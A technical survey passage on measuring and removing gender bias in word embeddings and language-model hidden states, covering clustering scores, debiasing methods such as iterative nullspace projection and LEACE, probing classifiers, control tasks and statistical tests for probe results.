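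The V-measure of the clusters fell by 58% on a collection of news text, to 0.42, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.61. Removing a two-dimensional gender subspace from the original vectors, with the same names added to the method's word list, lowered the V-measure by only 11% on the news text and 1% on Wikipedia. Gendered words and names in the text therefore account for part of the grouping that remains after projection.

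But a V-measure of 0.42 or 0.61 still corresponds to an accuracy of about 86% or 92% if the clusters are equal in size. Most of the remaining separation probably reflects ordinary topics, since the swap had cut the main link between topics and gendered words. Some may come from cues that the swap missed, such as "uterus", which has no male partner. The exact figures also depend on t-SNE, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied before clustering the words. This method reduces high-dimensional data to a flat map, keeping close neighbours together where possible.

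A simple control would be to repeat the test with a direction unrelated to gender, such as the difference between two random words, by selecting 500 words at each end, removing the direction and clustering again. If those words still score around 90%, then 92.5% for gender is what any direction would give in an embedding organised by topic. Gonen and Goldberg did not run this control, so they can compare their 92.5% only with the chance level of 51%, and beating chance is not enough to show that the remaining structure is gender.

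With hidden states, the few coordinates that dominate cosines can also determine how k-means splits the words, so standardising them matters here too. Subtracting the mean vector alone does not affect k-means, which depends only on distances between vectors, but it changes which neighbours are nearest by cosine.

### Whether the grouping is itself a harm

Gonen and Goldberg consider the grouping of stereotyped words more dangerous than their closeness to "he" or "she". Their example is a résumé-screening program trained on biased past decisions. The program isn't given the applicant's gender, but it can learn to mark down one word stereotyped as female and then mark down others with similar vectors. Removing the gender direction leaves those similarities in place.

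This argument holds whether the words are similar because of gender or because of topic. If more women than men write "netball" and "childcare" on their résumés, a program that penalises both words disadvantages women. An embedding trained on text with no gendered words would also allow this discrimination. Clusters and neighbours can therefore reveal an opportunity for discrimination by proxy without showing that the model has learned a stereotype.

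However, much of this similarity is what embeddings are meant to capture, since nurses and caregivers do related work. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" may each be stereotypically associated with men, but their association with each other has little to do with gender and should stay. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues make a similar concession about the neighbour measure, which carries some weight because Gonen and Goldberg are co-authors. They note that "chemist" may count as male after debiasing only because it is close to other scientific words that originally leaned male.

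Debiasing can also remove too much. *OSCaR* (2020) warns that aggressive projection weakens valid associations, such as the one between "pregnant" and "mother". In its example, a model estimated whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence did follow, but after debiasing the model gave that answer a probability of only 16%. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested analogies that should survive debiasing, such as boy is to girl as nephew is to niece. On news text, the error rate was 9.3% for the original embedding and 27.1% for the best version with a gender subspace removed.

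Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, tested whether the clustering of words leads to biased decisions in a task without gendered words. A program had to work out whom "they" refers to in sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". Dawkins measured bias as a gap, the program's accuracy when the answer fits a stereotype minus its accuracy when the answer goes against one.

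| Embedding | Cluster accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 99.8% | 17.4 |
| Hard-Debiased GloVe | 79.0% | 14.3 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 85.3% | 18.3 |
| RAN-GloVe | 80.4% | 10.2 |
| INLP-GloVe | 57.1% | 22.4 |

INLP is iterative nullspace projection, and RAN is a method that pushes apart neutral words whose similarity comes from gender. The embedding with the lowest cluster accuracy had the largest gap. Dawkins concludes that the reason for reducing such indirect bias is still unknown. The evidence is limited because the program also used ELMo vectors that hadn't been debiased, which could have supplied the stereotypes. But it does show that a lower cluster score can't replace a test of the task itself.

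### Methods that aim at the scores

After 2019, researchers began to design debiasing methods to lower cluster accuracy. For these methods, a low score is not independent evidence that bias has been removed, just as a direct bias of zero is not evidence that a method works if it sets every projection to zero.

The clearest case is Double-Hard Debias. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, against 1.8% for "man" and "woman". They therefore remove one further direction before the usual debiasing, and choose it as follows:

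1. Run a principal component analysis on the vectors and take the top components as candidates.
2. Remove one candidate from the vectors, then apply Hard Debias.
3. Cluster the 500 most male and 500 most female words and record the accuracy.
4. Repeat for each candidate and keep the one with the lowest accuracy.

This method selected the second component in GloVe and the eighth in word2vec. Wang and colleagues report cluster accuracy for the 100, 500 and 1,000 words most biased toward each gender.

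| Embedding | Words per gender | Hard Debias | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100 | 59.0% | 51.5% |
| GloVe | 500 | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| GloVe | 1,000 | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| word2vec | 100 | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| word2vec | 500 | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| word2vec | 1,000 | 79.8% | 56.7% |

The search selects for the lowest score, so the score it finds will be low partly by luck. In word2vec, accuracy is 52.3%, close to chance, on the 500 words per gender used in the search, but 71.0% on the 100 most extreme of those words per gender. The direction it found breaks up the clusters in the larger set, but the most gendered words still largely separate by gender.

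Measures that were not used in the search give a fairer test, and their results are mixed. In GloVe, the WEAT effect size for career and family barely moved, from 1.55 with Hard Debias to 1.53. But in a task that requires matching "he" or "she" to an occupation, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 19.7 points to 7.7 on the harder type of sentence. This drop is much better evidence for the method than its cluster scores are.

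Other methods also lower the cluster scores. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) uses the clustering definition of bias to choose which direction to remove. *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* (2019) reduces accuracy in word2vec to 95.9%, 87.4% and 74.3% after two, four and six projections. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) learns a single direction whose removal lowers the V-measure in GloVe sharply from 1.0, while removing the usual principal component has a smaller effect. If removing one direction is enough to break up the clusters, a low score is weak evidence that the gender information is gone, because k-means then splits the words along the next largest difference.

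Ravfogel and colleagues' results with iterative nullspace projection show that gender information can remain after clustering no longer detects it. After 35 rounds on GloVe, the V-measure fell from 100% to 0.31%, but a small neural network could still recover the words' gender labels with 85.0% accuracy. The neighbour correlation for occupations fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. *Shielded Representations* (2023), which extends the idea to nonlinear classifiers, lowers that correlation further, to 0.598.

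*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) focuses on neighbours instead. It introduces the RAN method and a score based on the share of a word's neighbours whose similarity to it depends on gender beyond a set threshold. In Dawkins's tests, RAN did best on this score, as expected because it was designed around it, but cluster accuracy was still 80.4%.

Scores for the same method vary between papers. For word2vec after Hard Debias, with 500 words per gender, Gonen and Goldberg report 92.5% and Wang and colleagues report 74.3%. Wang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length 1, and the lists of excluded words may also differ. The 18-point gap is larger than many of the improvements that researchers claim for new methods, so a comparison is reliable only if the same script scores all the embeddings on the same words. The debiasing method should also never have used those words,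 so that the test is independent.

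## Training a classifier to predict gender

A classifier is trained on gender labels, so it can detect a gender difference that k-means misses because another difference is larger. Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier to find gender information that remained after debiasing.

### The procedure

1. Label each vector female or male. The vectors can belong to words or, in a contextual model, to single occurrences of words.
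2. Divide the vectors into a training set and a test set, often 80% and 20%.
3. Fit a classifier on the training set, and choose its settings there too.
4. Measure accuracy on the test set and compare it with the share of the larger class.

A linear classifier computes the score f(x) = w · x + b for an embedding x and predicts "female" if the score is positive. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both have this form and differ only in how they fit w and b. High accuracy shows that a flat boundary separates the female and male embeddings. The gender direction is g = w/‖w‖. If the analyst standardised the coordinates before training, they must divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before computing g, or g will not be the correct direction for the original embeddings.

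An SVM with a radial basis function kernel computes f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b. The sum runs over the training vectors xᵢ, yᵢ is +1 for female and −1 for male, and training sets the weights αᵢ. The SVM's boundary can curve, so unlike a linear classifier, it has no single weight vector w in the embedding space to serve as a gender direction. With a large γ, only the closest training vectors affect the score, and the test becomes similar to counting gendered neighbours.

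### What the labels mean

| Label | Example | What high accuracy on unseen words or sentences shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gender by definition | "queen" is female, "king" is male | The vectors encode a part of the words' meaning |
| Stereotype of a gender-neutral word | "nurse" is female, "carpenter" is male | The vectors encode the stereotype, or a topic that coincides with it |
| Explicit marker in the sentence | "She is a doctor" is female | The marker's gender reaches the vector |

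High accuracy is desirable in the first and last rows. In the middle row it may point to a stereotype, but only if the labels come from outside the embedding. Hai and Li took their labels from US labour statistics, so "manager" was male and "accountant" female. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled GloVe words by their projection on "he" minus "she", and a linear SVM separated the two genders with 100% accuracy. That result is as circular as the clustering scores before debiasing, because the labels came from the embedding itself.

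Even with independent labels, a classifier may separate topics instead of genders, as k-means can. Training on "queen" and "king" and testing on occupations makes this error much less likely, since the training words have little to do with occupations.

Some labels fit none of the three rows. For its probes on gender-associated wording, *It's How You Ask* had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests in two versions. One version had more hedges, tag questions and words like "we", which research associates with women, and the other had fewer. The probes' near-perfect accuracy shows that the probed model's vectors differ between the two styles, but not that the model connects either style with women.

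### Splits that give away the answer

In a contextual model, the vectors for different occurrences of a word resemble each other. If some occurrences of "queen" are in the training set and others are in the test set, the classifier can label the test occurrences correctly by recognizing the word, without detecting gender.

Suppose we have 100 sentences for each word in three gender pairs, queen–king, aunt–uncle and nun–monk. Each word's vector in a sentence has a component of length 1 that it shares with its partner (royalty, family or monastic life), another of length 1 that is unique to the word, and a little noise. The female words have no component in common, so the vectors don't encode gender. In a second version, every female word also has +0.25 on a gender coordinate and every male word has −0.25. A linear SVM would score as follows.

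| Test set | Accuracy without gender | Accuracy with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 100% | 100% |
| All sentences of one word | 0% | 0% |
| All sentences of one pair | 50% | 100% |

If the sentences are split at random, the training set contains all six words, and the classifier recognises them in the test set. If the test set contains only "queen", the only royal word in the training set is "king", so the classifier associates royalty with male. The gender coordinate adds 0.21 to the score of "queen", but royalty and the constant b subtract 0.50, so the classifier labels "queen" male. Only the split by pair distinguishes the version with the gender coordinate from the version without it. Without that coordinate, "queen" and "king" get the same score, so the classifier labels only one of them correctly.

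The analyst should keep related examples on the same side of the split between training and test data. For words gendered by definition, this means both members of a pair, along with their plurals and capitalised forms. For stereotyped occupations, it means all occurrences of a word. For sentences with a marker, it means both versions of a template, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Even then, the classifier may only have learned to recognise "he" and "she". Training on the pronouns and testing on "husband" and "wife" would show whether it has learned something more general. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule in tests of image models, splitting photographs of faces by person and chest X-rays by patient.

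### Gender during the training of a language model

*The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) used classifiers to track how a language model represented gender during training. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The researchers trained it on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia for 40 epochs (passes through the text), and repeated this with three different random seeds. At many points during training, they took the model's static input embeddings for 82 gender pairs and trained a linear classifier on 80% of them.

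Accuracy on the other 20% reached about 85% by the end of the first epoch and settled at about 93% after three. Most of the information ended up in one coordinate, which the paper calls the gender unit. A classifier that used only this coordinate was at chance early on but reached about 90% after four epochs. A classifier that used all the remaining coordinates matched the full classifier at first, then got worse and fell below the gender-unit classifier during the second epoch.

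Van der Wal and colleagues distinguish three phases of training. In the formation phase, the dominant coordinate keeps changing until the final gender unit emerges about 30% of the way through the first epoch. In the consolidation phase, the embeddings gradually reorganise around that unit. In the specialisation phase, from about the third epoch, the gender signal grows stronger. The gender unit mainly separates female words from all others, while the remaining coordinates mainly separate male words.

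The 93% figure may be somewhat off, because the 82 pairs come from about 40 by adding plurals and capitalised forms, and the train-test split did not keep forms of the same word together. The 90% for the gender unit is more convincing, since a classifier with only one number per word can hardly memorise words. The two figures differ by about one test word. Other models may not concentrate gender in a single unit, and the Dutch BERT that Klein and colleagues trained did not.

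Van der Wal and colleagues scored 54 occupations by training a linear SVM on nine of the pairs and projecting the occupations onto the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. The average absolute projection grew fastest in the first half of the first epoch and levelled off in the last 20 epochs. Part of this growth could come from longer vectors, because the team did not divide the projections by vector length. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the training text, leaned female earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. An occupation's frequency was at first the best predictor of its score, but the share of women in the occupation later predicted it better, with a correlation of about 0.4.

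They also compared these projections with a sentence test. For each occupation, the test measures whether a sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" is closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, averaged over 276 templates. At the end of training, the two scores correlated at 0.6 across occupations. The sentence test uses cosines between the model's last hidden states, so this result relates two internal measures and is weak evidence of what the model would write.

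### Removing one direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection uses classifiers to remove gender and to find out how many directions carry it. Ravfogel and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier for gender and take its weight vector w.
2. Replace every vector x by x − (x · w)w/‖w‖², which leaves no component along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the larger class.

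Each new w is at right angles to the earlier ones. In GloVe, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing the differences within Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs instead left accuracy at 80.7%. For BERT's vectors of short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, far more than people would think to choose by hand.

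However, the number of rounds is a poor measure of how widely gender is spread. In the GloVe experiment, the classifier had three classes (male, female and neutral), so each round could remove up to three directions. More generally, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes a single direction, the difference between the average female and the average male vector. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the neighbours of random words less. The iterative method got better WEAT scores, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

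Removing gender information by repeatedly training a classifier and removing its direction can take several rounds, even when the genders' averages differ along only one direction. In the earlier example of two correlated coordinates, suppose the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the coordinates are normally distributed with variance 1. The best linear classifier has direction (0.78, −0.62) and an accuracy of 95%. Removing that direction leaves (0.62, 0.78), along which the averages still differ, so the next classifier has an accuracy of 68%. A second round of removal brings accuracy down to chance, whereas removing (1, 0) does so in one round.

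The count thus measures how many directions a sequence of classifiers can use, which also depends on correlations unrelated to gender. It is still useful for comparing two sets of vectors if the classifier, its settings and the stopping rule are the same for both.

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to their model after epoch 1 and after epoch 40. It reduced the bias in the sentence test much more after epoch 40, which fits the finding that gender becomes concentrated during training. The model predicted text almost as well after three rounds, but a fourth began to harm its predictions. The first round also shrank the female projections of occupations but increased the average male projection, probably because the gender unit mostly encodes the female side. Anyone who removes a direction should therefore check female-leaning and male-leaning words separately.

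### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* why removing one direction can be enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, on any convex loss (the kind of error measure that logistic regression and SVMs minimise), exactly when the two classes have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector, and with a convex loss, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at that average score. So if the two average vectors are the same, the classifier can do no better than if every vector were that one point, in which case a constant guess is optimal.

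Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors, and W rescales the space to have the same variance in every direction. P projects onto the direction in which the class averages differ after this rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For two genders, this removes only one dimension.

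Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors of biographies labelled with gender and profession. After the edit, logistic regression could no longer predict gender, while accuracy for profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier had recognised men and women in the same profession at different rates, and the edit reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

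A likely explanation is that equal averages over all biographies can hide differences within a profession. Suppose that 80% of nurses and 20% of surgeons are women, that there are equally many nurses and surgeons, and that one remaining coordinate has these values:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Surgeons | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The average is 0.8 for both women (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.6) and men (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.0), so the guarantee holds. Among nurses alone, a cut-off at 0.3 separates the genders perfectly. Even over the whole group, the rule "female if below 0.8" is right 80% of the time, because it picks out the nurses. Logistic regression would not find this rule, since it minimises a convex loss rather than the number of errors.

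He et al. proved that this conflict is unavoidable for binary labels. If the attribute is associated with the task, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal for the task. After LEACE, classifiers could still predict sensitive attributes within task groups in all four image models they tested on faces. Ravfogel et al. had noticed the problem earlier, and in their biography experiments they trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. For occupation words, the corresponding check is to test the classifier within one field, such as medicine.

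The guarantee also covers only the vectors used to fit LEACE. Logistic regression trained and tested on those same vectors is guaranteed to perform at chance, so a meaningful test requires vectors that were not used to fit LEACE.

### What nonlinear classifiers still recover

If female words lie at −1 and +1 on some coordinate and male words lie at 0, both groups can average 0. A linear classifier trained in the usual way will not detect the difference, but a curved boundary separates the words perfectly.

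Large language models retain much gender information of this kind. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to the middle layer of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, again using biographies. A small neural network then predicted gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the larger class. Accuracy ranged from 53.9% in Gemma-3-12B to 88.9% in Llama-3.2-3B. The average fell to 68.7% when they also removed the two directions in which the genders' variances differed most.

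Avitan and colleagues' own method repeatedly trains a neural network to predict gender, then shifts each vector to make the prediction harder while keeping the vector close to the region of natural vectors. This reduced the average to 53.9% and lowered profession accuracy by 1.4 points. The 53.9% somewhat overstates the method's success, because they report the round that came closest to chance on the test data, among those that kept the loss of profession accuracy within a limit.

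Word vectors may still encode gender even if one nonlinear classifier fails to predict it. After 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection on GloVe, an SVM with a radial basis function kernel predicted gender no better than chance, but a small neural network could still recover it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

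In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove that, under strong conditions, no classifier can recover gender from the vectors their method produces. They train one network to compress each vector and another to rebuild the original from the compressed vector and the gender label, penalizing any statistical dependence between the compressed vector and gender. If the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is zero, the compressed vector contains no gender information and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of gender, which is not true of biographies, where profession and gender are correlated. Training may also fall short of perfect rebuilding and zero dependence. In BERT, gender accuracy fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. In Llama-3.2-1B, a classifier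 still predicted gender correctly 63% of the time at a setting that kept profession accuracy at about 81%.

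## Testing whether a classifier result is informative

A classifier's accuracy depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the vectors. It can score high by memorising individual words or score at chance because it had too few useful examples, and these two problems need separate checks.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise. The real task is to predict each word's part of speech from its vector. In the control task, each distinct word gets one random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can only get them right by remembering the label for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

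| Vectors | Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's input embeddings | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

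The large neural network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the random labels, so its small advantage may come from memorising. The table also shows that accuracy alone is a poor way to compare vectors. A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained layer, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher, which suggests that it relies less on recognising words.

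Suppose an analyst tests a gender probe on 1,000 occurrences of occupation words, 800 of which belong to occupations that are also in the training set. On random labels, a probe that has memorised its training labels gets those 800 right and half of the other 200, for an accuracy of 90%. On the real stereotype labels the probe scores 94%, so its selectivity is only 4 points. But if it also got all 800 familiar occurrences right, it got 140 of the 200 new ones right (70%), well above chance. Selectivity is low because the familiar occurrences add nothing to the difference between the two scores. The analyst can remove them by splitting the data by word, so that no occupation is in both the training and test sets. Accuracy on random labels then falls to 50% for any probe.

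Classifiers can memorise labels especially easily in studies of gender bias because the word lists are short. With 300 occupations and 768-dimensional vectors, even a linear probe can learn any set of labels, so a random split of sentences would give a selectivity near zero whatever the vectors encode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive rather than as evidence that the property is absent.

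*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for giving "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. Gender labels taken from the sentence raise the same problem, because "nurse" can then be female in one sentence and male in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe looked unselective on the control task, while its other tests suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

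One solution is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning. The outcome they predict is more common at early steps, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the step. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same step. For gender, the analyst could shuffle the "he" and "she" labels among sentences about the same occupation. Each occupation keeps its share of "she" labels, so any accuracy above the control's cannot come from recognising the occupation.

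### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who knows the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

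1. Send the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of classes. For two genders this is 1 bit per label.
2. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far. The receiver can do the same and gets an identical probe.
3. Use the probe to send the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all n labels have arrived.

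The total is L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ). The sum runs over the labels after the first block, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label yᵢ for the vector xᵢ. The compression is n log₂K / L.

In this made-up example, an analyst sends 800 gender labels using vectors from two models. For simplicity, each probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

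| Labels | Model A: probability | Model A: bits | Model B: probability | Model B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe | 100 | no probe | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.60 | 74 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 401–800 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | 142 | | 405 |

The compression is 5.6 for model A and 2.0 for model B. Probes trained on all 800 labels might still reach the same accuracy on both, and then only the description length would show that gender is easier to learn from model A's vectors.

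Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large neural network as the probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the random ones, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On ELMo's input embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was also higher (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe designs on these embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but description length was never shorter for the random labels.

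The method needs care with short word lists. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, which would be a single word in a list of 1,000. A small training block can also make a probe overconfident. If it gives probability 0.9 to its guesses but is right only half the time, each label takes 1.74 bits on average to send, more than it would take without a probe. As with a train-test split, related examples should stay together in one block. A short code shows that gender information is easy to extract from the vectors, but not whether that information affects what the model does.

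### Shuffled labels and untrained models

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control to run. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels in each fold and leaves the vectors and test labels unchanged. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models scored between 69% and 91% on a three-class task, but averaged 33.2% after shuffling. A shuffled score above chance points to a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the best layer on the test data. Shuffling can catch such a fault only if the analyst repeats every choice in each shuffle.

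Shuffling the labels many times gives a significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the formula p = (1 + b)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles on which the classifier scores at least as high as it does with the real labels. With 100 shuffles, p can't be lower than about 0.01.

A chance-level score on shuffled labels is weak evidence of what a probe has detected. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles as a British or a Chinese academic. A probe on the hidden states identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy, against 49.9% after shuffling. They report the difference as a selectivity of 46.9 points. But they shuffled labels between texts instead of giving each word a fixed random label, so this figure is essentially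 the accuracy minus 50 points. The prompts also stated the nationality, so the probe may have detected only that statement, as a gender probe may detect only the word "she".

When the classes are unequal, training on shuffled labels can give too low a baseline. Jackson and colleagues also predicted whether the academic was a postdoc or a student. Always guessing "postdoc" would be right two-thirds of the time, but the probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 57.5% accuracy.

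Another simple check is to train a classifier on the text alone. It would score 100% on sentences containing "he" or "she", so a probe that does equally well on hidden states adds no evidence that the model has processed gender. In the nationality study, the text classifier scored only 37.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because texts written from the same template resemble each other but have different labels, as with "queen" and "king" in the earlier example. If so, this classifier was a weak baseline for judging the probe.

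An untrained model has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with 100 untrained copies, using probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the untrained copies. Probes can do well on untrained models because different words still enter the model as different vectors, and random layers preserve some of that difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.60 to 0.68 for detecting concepts in untrained versions of three recent models, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions.

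A classifier using an untrained model's representations can separate "The man is a doctor" from "The woman is a doctor" if "man" and "woman" both occur in the classifier's training sentences. If the analyst trains the classifier on some gender pairs and tests it on others, accuracy should be at chance, because fully random weights don't link "woman" to "aunt". A different control keeps the trained input embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. When Voita and Titov did this to ELMo, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a related baseline, with random layers and newly trained embeddings, to separate information that a probe can merely decode from information that the layers acquired in training.

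Shuffled labels cannot reveal a shortcut present in the real data. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first compared biased prompts with control prompts that also contained an instruction to reason objectively. Probes on two models with more than 70 billion parameters scored above 99%, even at early layers, because they detected the extra instruction. Huang and colleagues then gave each set of prompts its own instruction, with the same structure in both sets but encouraging the bias in one and discouraging it in the other. Accuracy was still 93.9% for social biases and over 98% for the other three kinds of bias. The two instructions still differ in wording, so these probes may also be detecting the instruction.

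### Why a perfect score cannot rank models

Hai and Li examined what probe scores can distinguish. They combined 340 sentence contexts about occupations, traits and activities with marker pairs such as "man" and "woman", producing 340 sentence pairs each for gender, race, religion and age. They also wrote 680 neutral sentences per attribute, using the same contexts with "person" or "individual". For each of six models, they trained logistic regression on the average hidden state of each sentence at the middle layer.

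When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, but the separation s ranged from 8.3 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 39.8 for age in GPT-2 XL. Hai and Li measured s as the distance between the two groups' average vectors in units of the spread within the groups. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the best possible AUC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is already 0.998 at s = 4, so the AUC can't distinguish a separation of 8 from one of 40.

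The task is also easy because Hai and Li reused eight marker pairs per attribute across contexts, although they kept both versions of each context in the same fold. The probe could therefore recognise "man" and "woman" from the training sentences, and an untrained model might well score close to 1 too.

With markers in only 90 of 300 sentences and random labels for the 210 neutral ones, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. For a fraction α of marked sentences, Hai and Li proved that the best possible AUC is

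AUC(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The formula assumes that neutral sentences lie midway between the two groups. AUC compares a random female-labelled sentence with a random male-labelled one, and each term covers one case:

- Both sentences have a marker, with probability α². Their average scores are s apart.
- Only one has a marker, with probability 2α(1 − α). The gap is then s/2, because the other sentence lies in the middle.
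- Neither has a marker, with probability (1 − α)². The comparison is a coin toss.

If the groups are well separated, both Φ terms are close to 1 and the formula reduces to 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2. For α = 0.3, the three terms of the full formula are 0.09, 0.42 and 0.245, which add up to 0.755. The measured scores are 0.03 to 0.08 lower because a probe trained on so few marked sentences performs worse than the best possible probe.

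Hai and Li used the separation from the fully marked sentences to predict the AUC at nine values of α, with a median error of 0.015. At separations this large, the formula gives nearly the same curve for every model, so the agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic of mixing marked and unmarked sentences. The more useful result is that, at α = 0.3, the ranking of the 24 combinations by AUC correlated at 0.85 with their ranking by separation. When marked examples are scarce, a probe learns faster from well-separated groups, which is also why description length is informative when accuracy is not.

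Under the same assumptions, the limit applies to every classifier, including nonlinear ones. Across 72 tests on the six models, the median AUC of a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel was 0.068 below that of the linear probe, and that of a small neural network was 0.015 below. A more flexible classifier is therefore unlikely to improve a weak result at this sample size.

### When chance-level accuracy means too little data

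If scores have nothing to do with labels, the AUC still varies around 0.5 by chance. For n₊ female-labelled and n₋ male-labelled test examples, its standard deviation is

σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 n₊n₋)]

With 150 of each, σ₀ = √(301/270,000) = 0.033. This holds for one held-out test set, but cross-validation makes the AUC vary more because the probes for different folds share training labels. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random vectors and found a standard deviation 1.17 to 1.31 times as large, so they multiply σ₀ by 1.4 to be safe. A one-sided test at the 5% level then requires an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.645 × 1.4 × 0.033, or about 0.58, to distinguish a result from chance.

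The correction matters because repeating cross-validation with five random seeds on the same sentences does not provide five independent results. When Hai and Li treated the seeds as independent, the test detected a signal in random vectors 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. With the correction factor of 1.4, the rate was 1.7% to 4.1%.

The table below applies their formulas to three sample sizes, assuming classes of equal size and well-separated groups. The last column gives the smallest share of marked sentences at which the best possible probe has an 80% chance of passing the test.

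| Sentences | AUC needed | Marked share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 23% |
| 300 | 0.58 | 12% |
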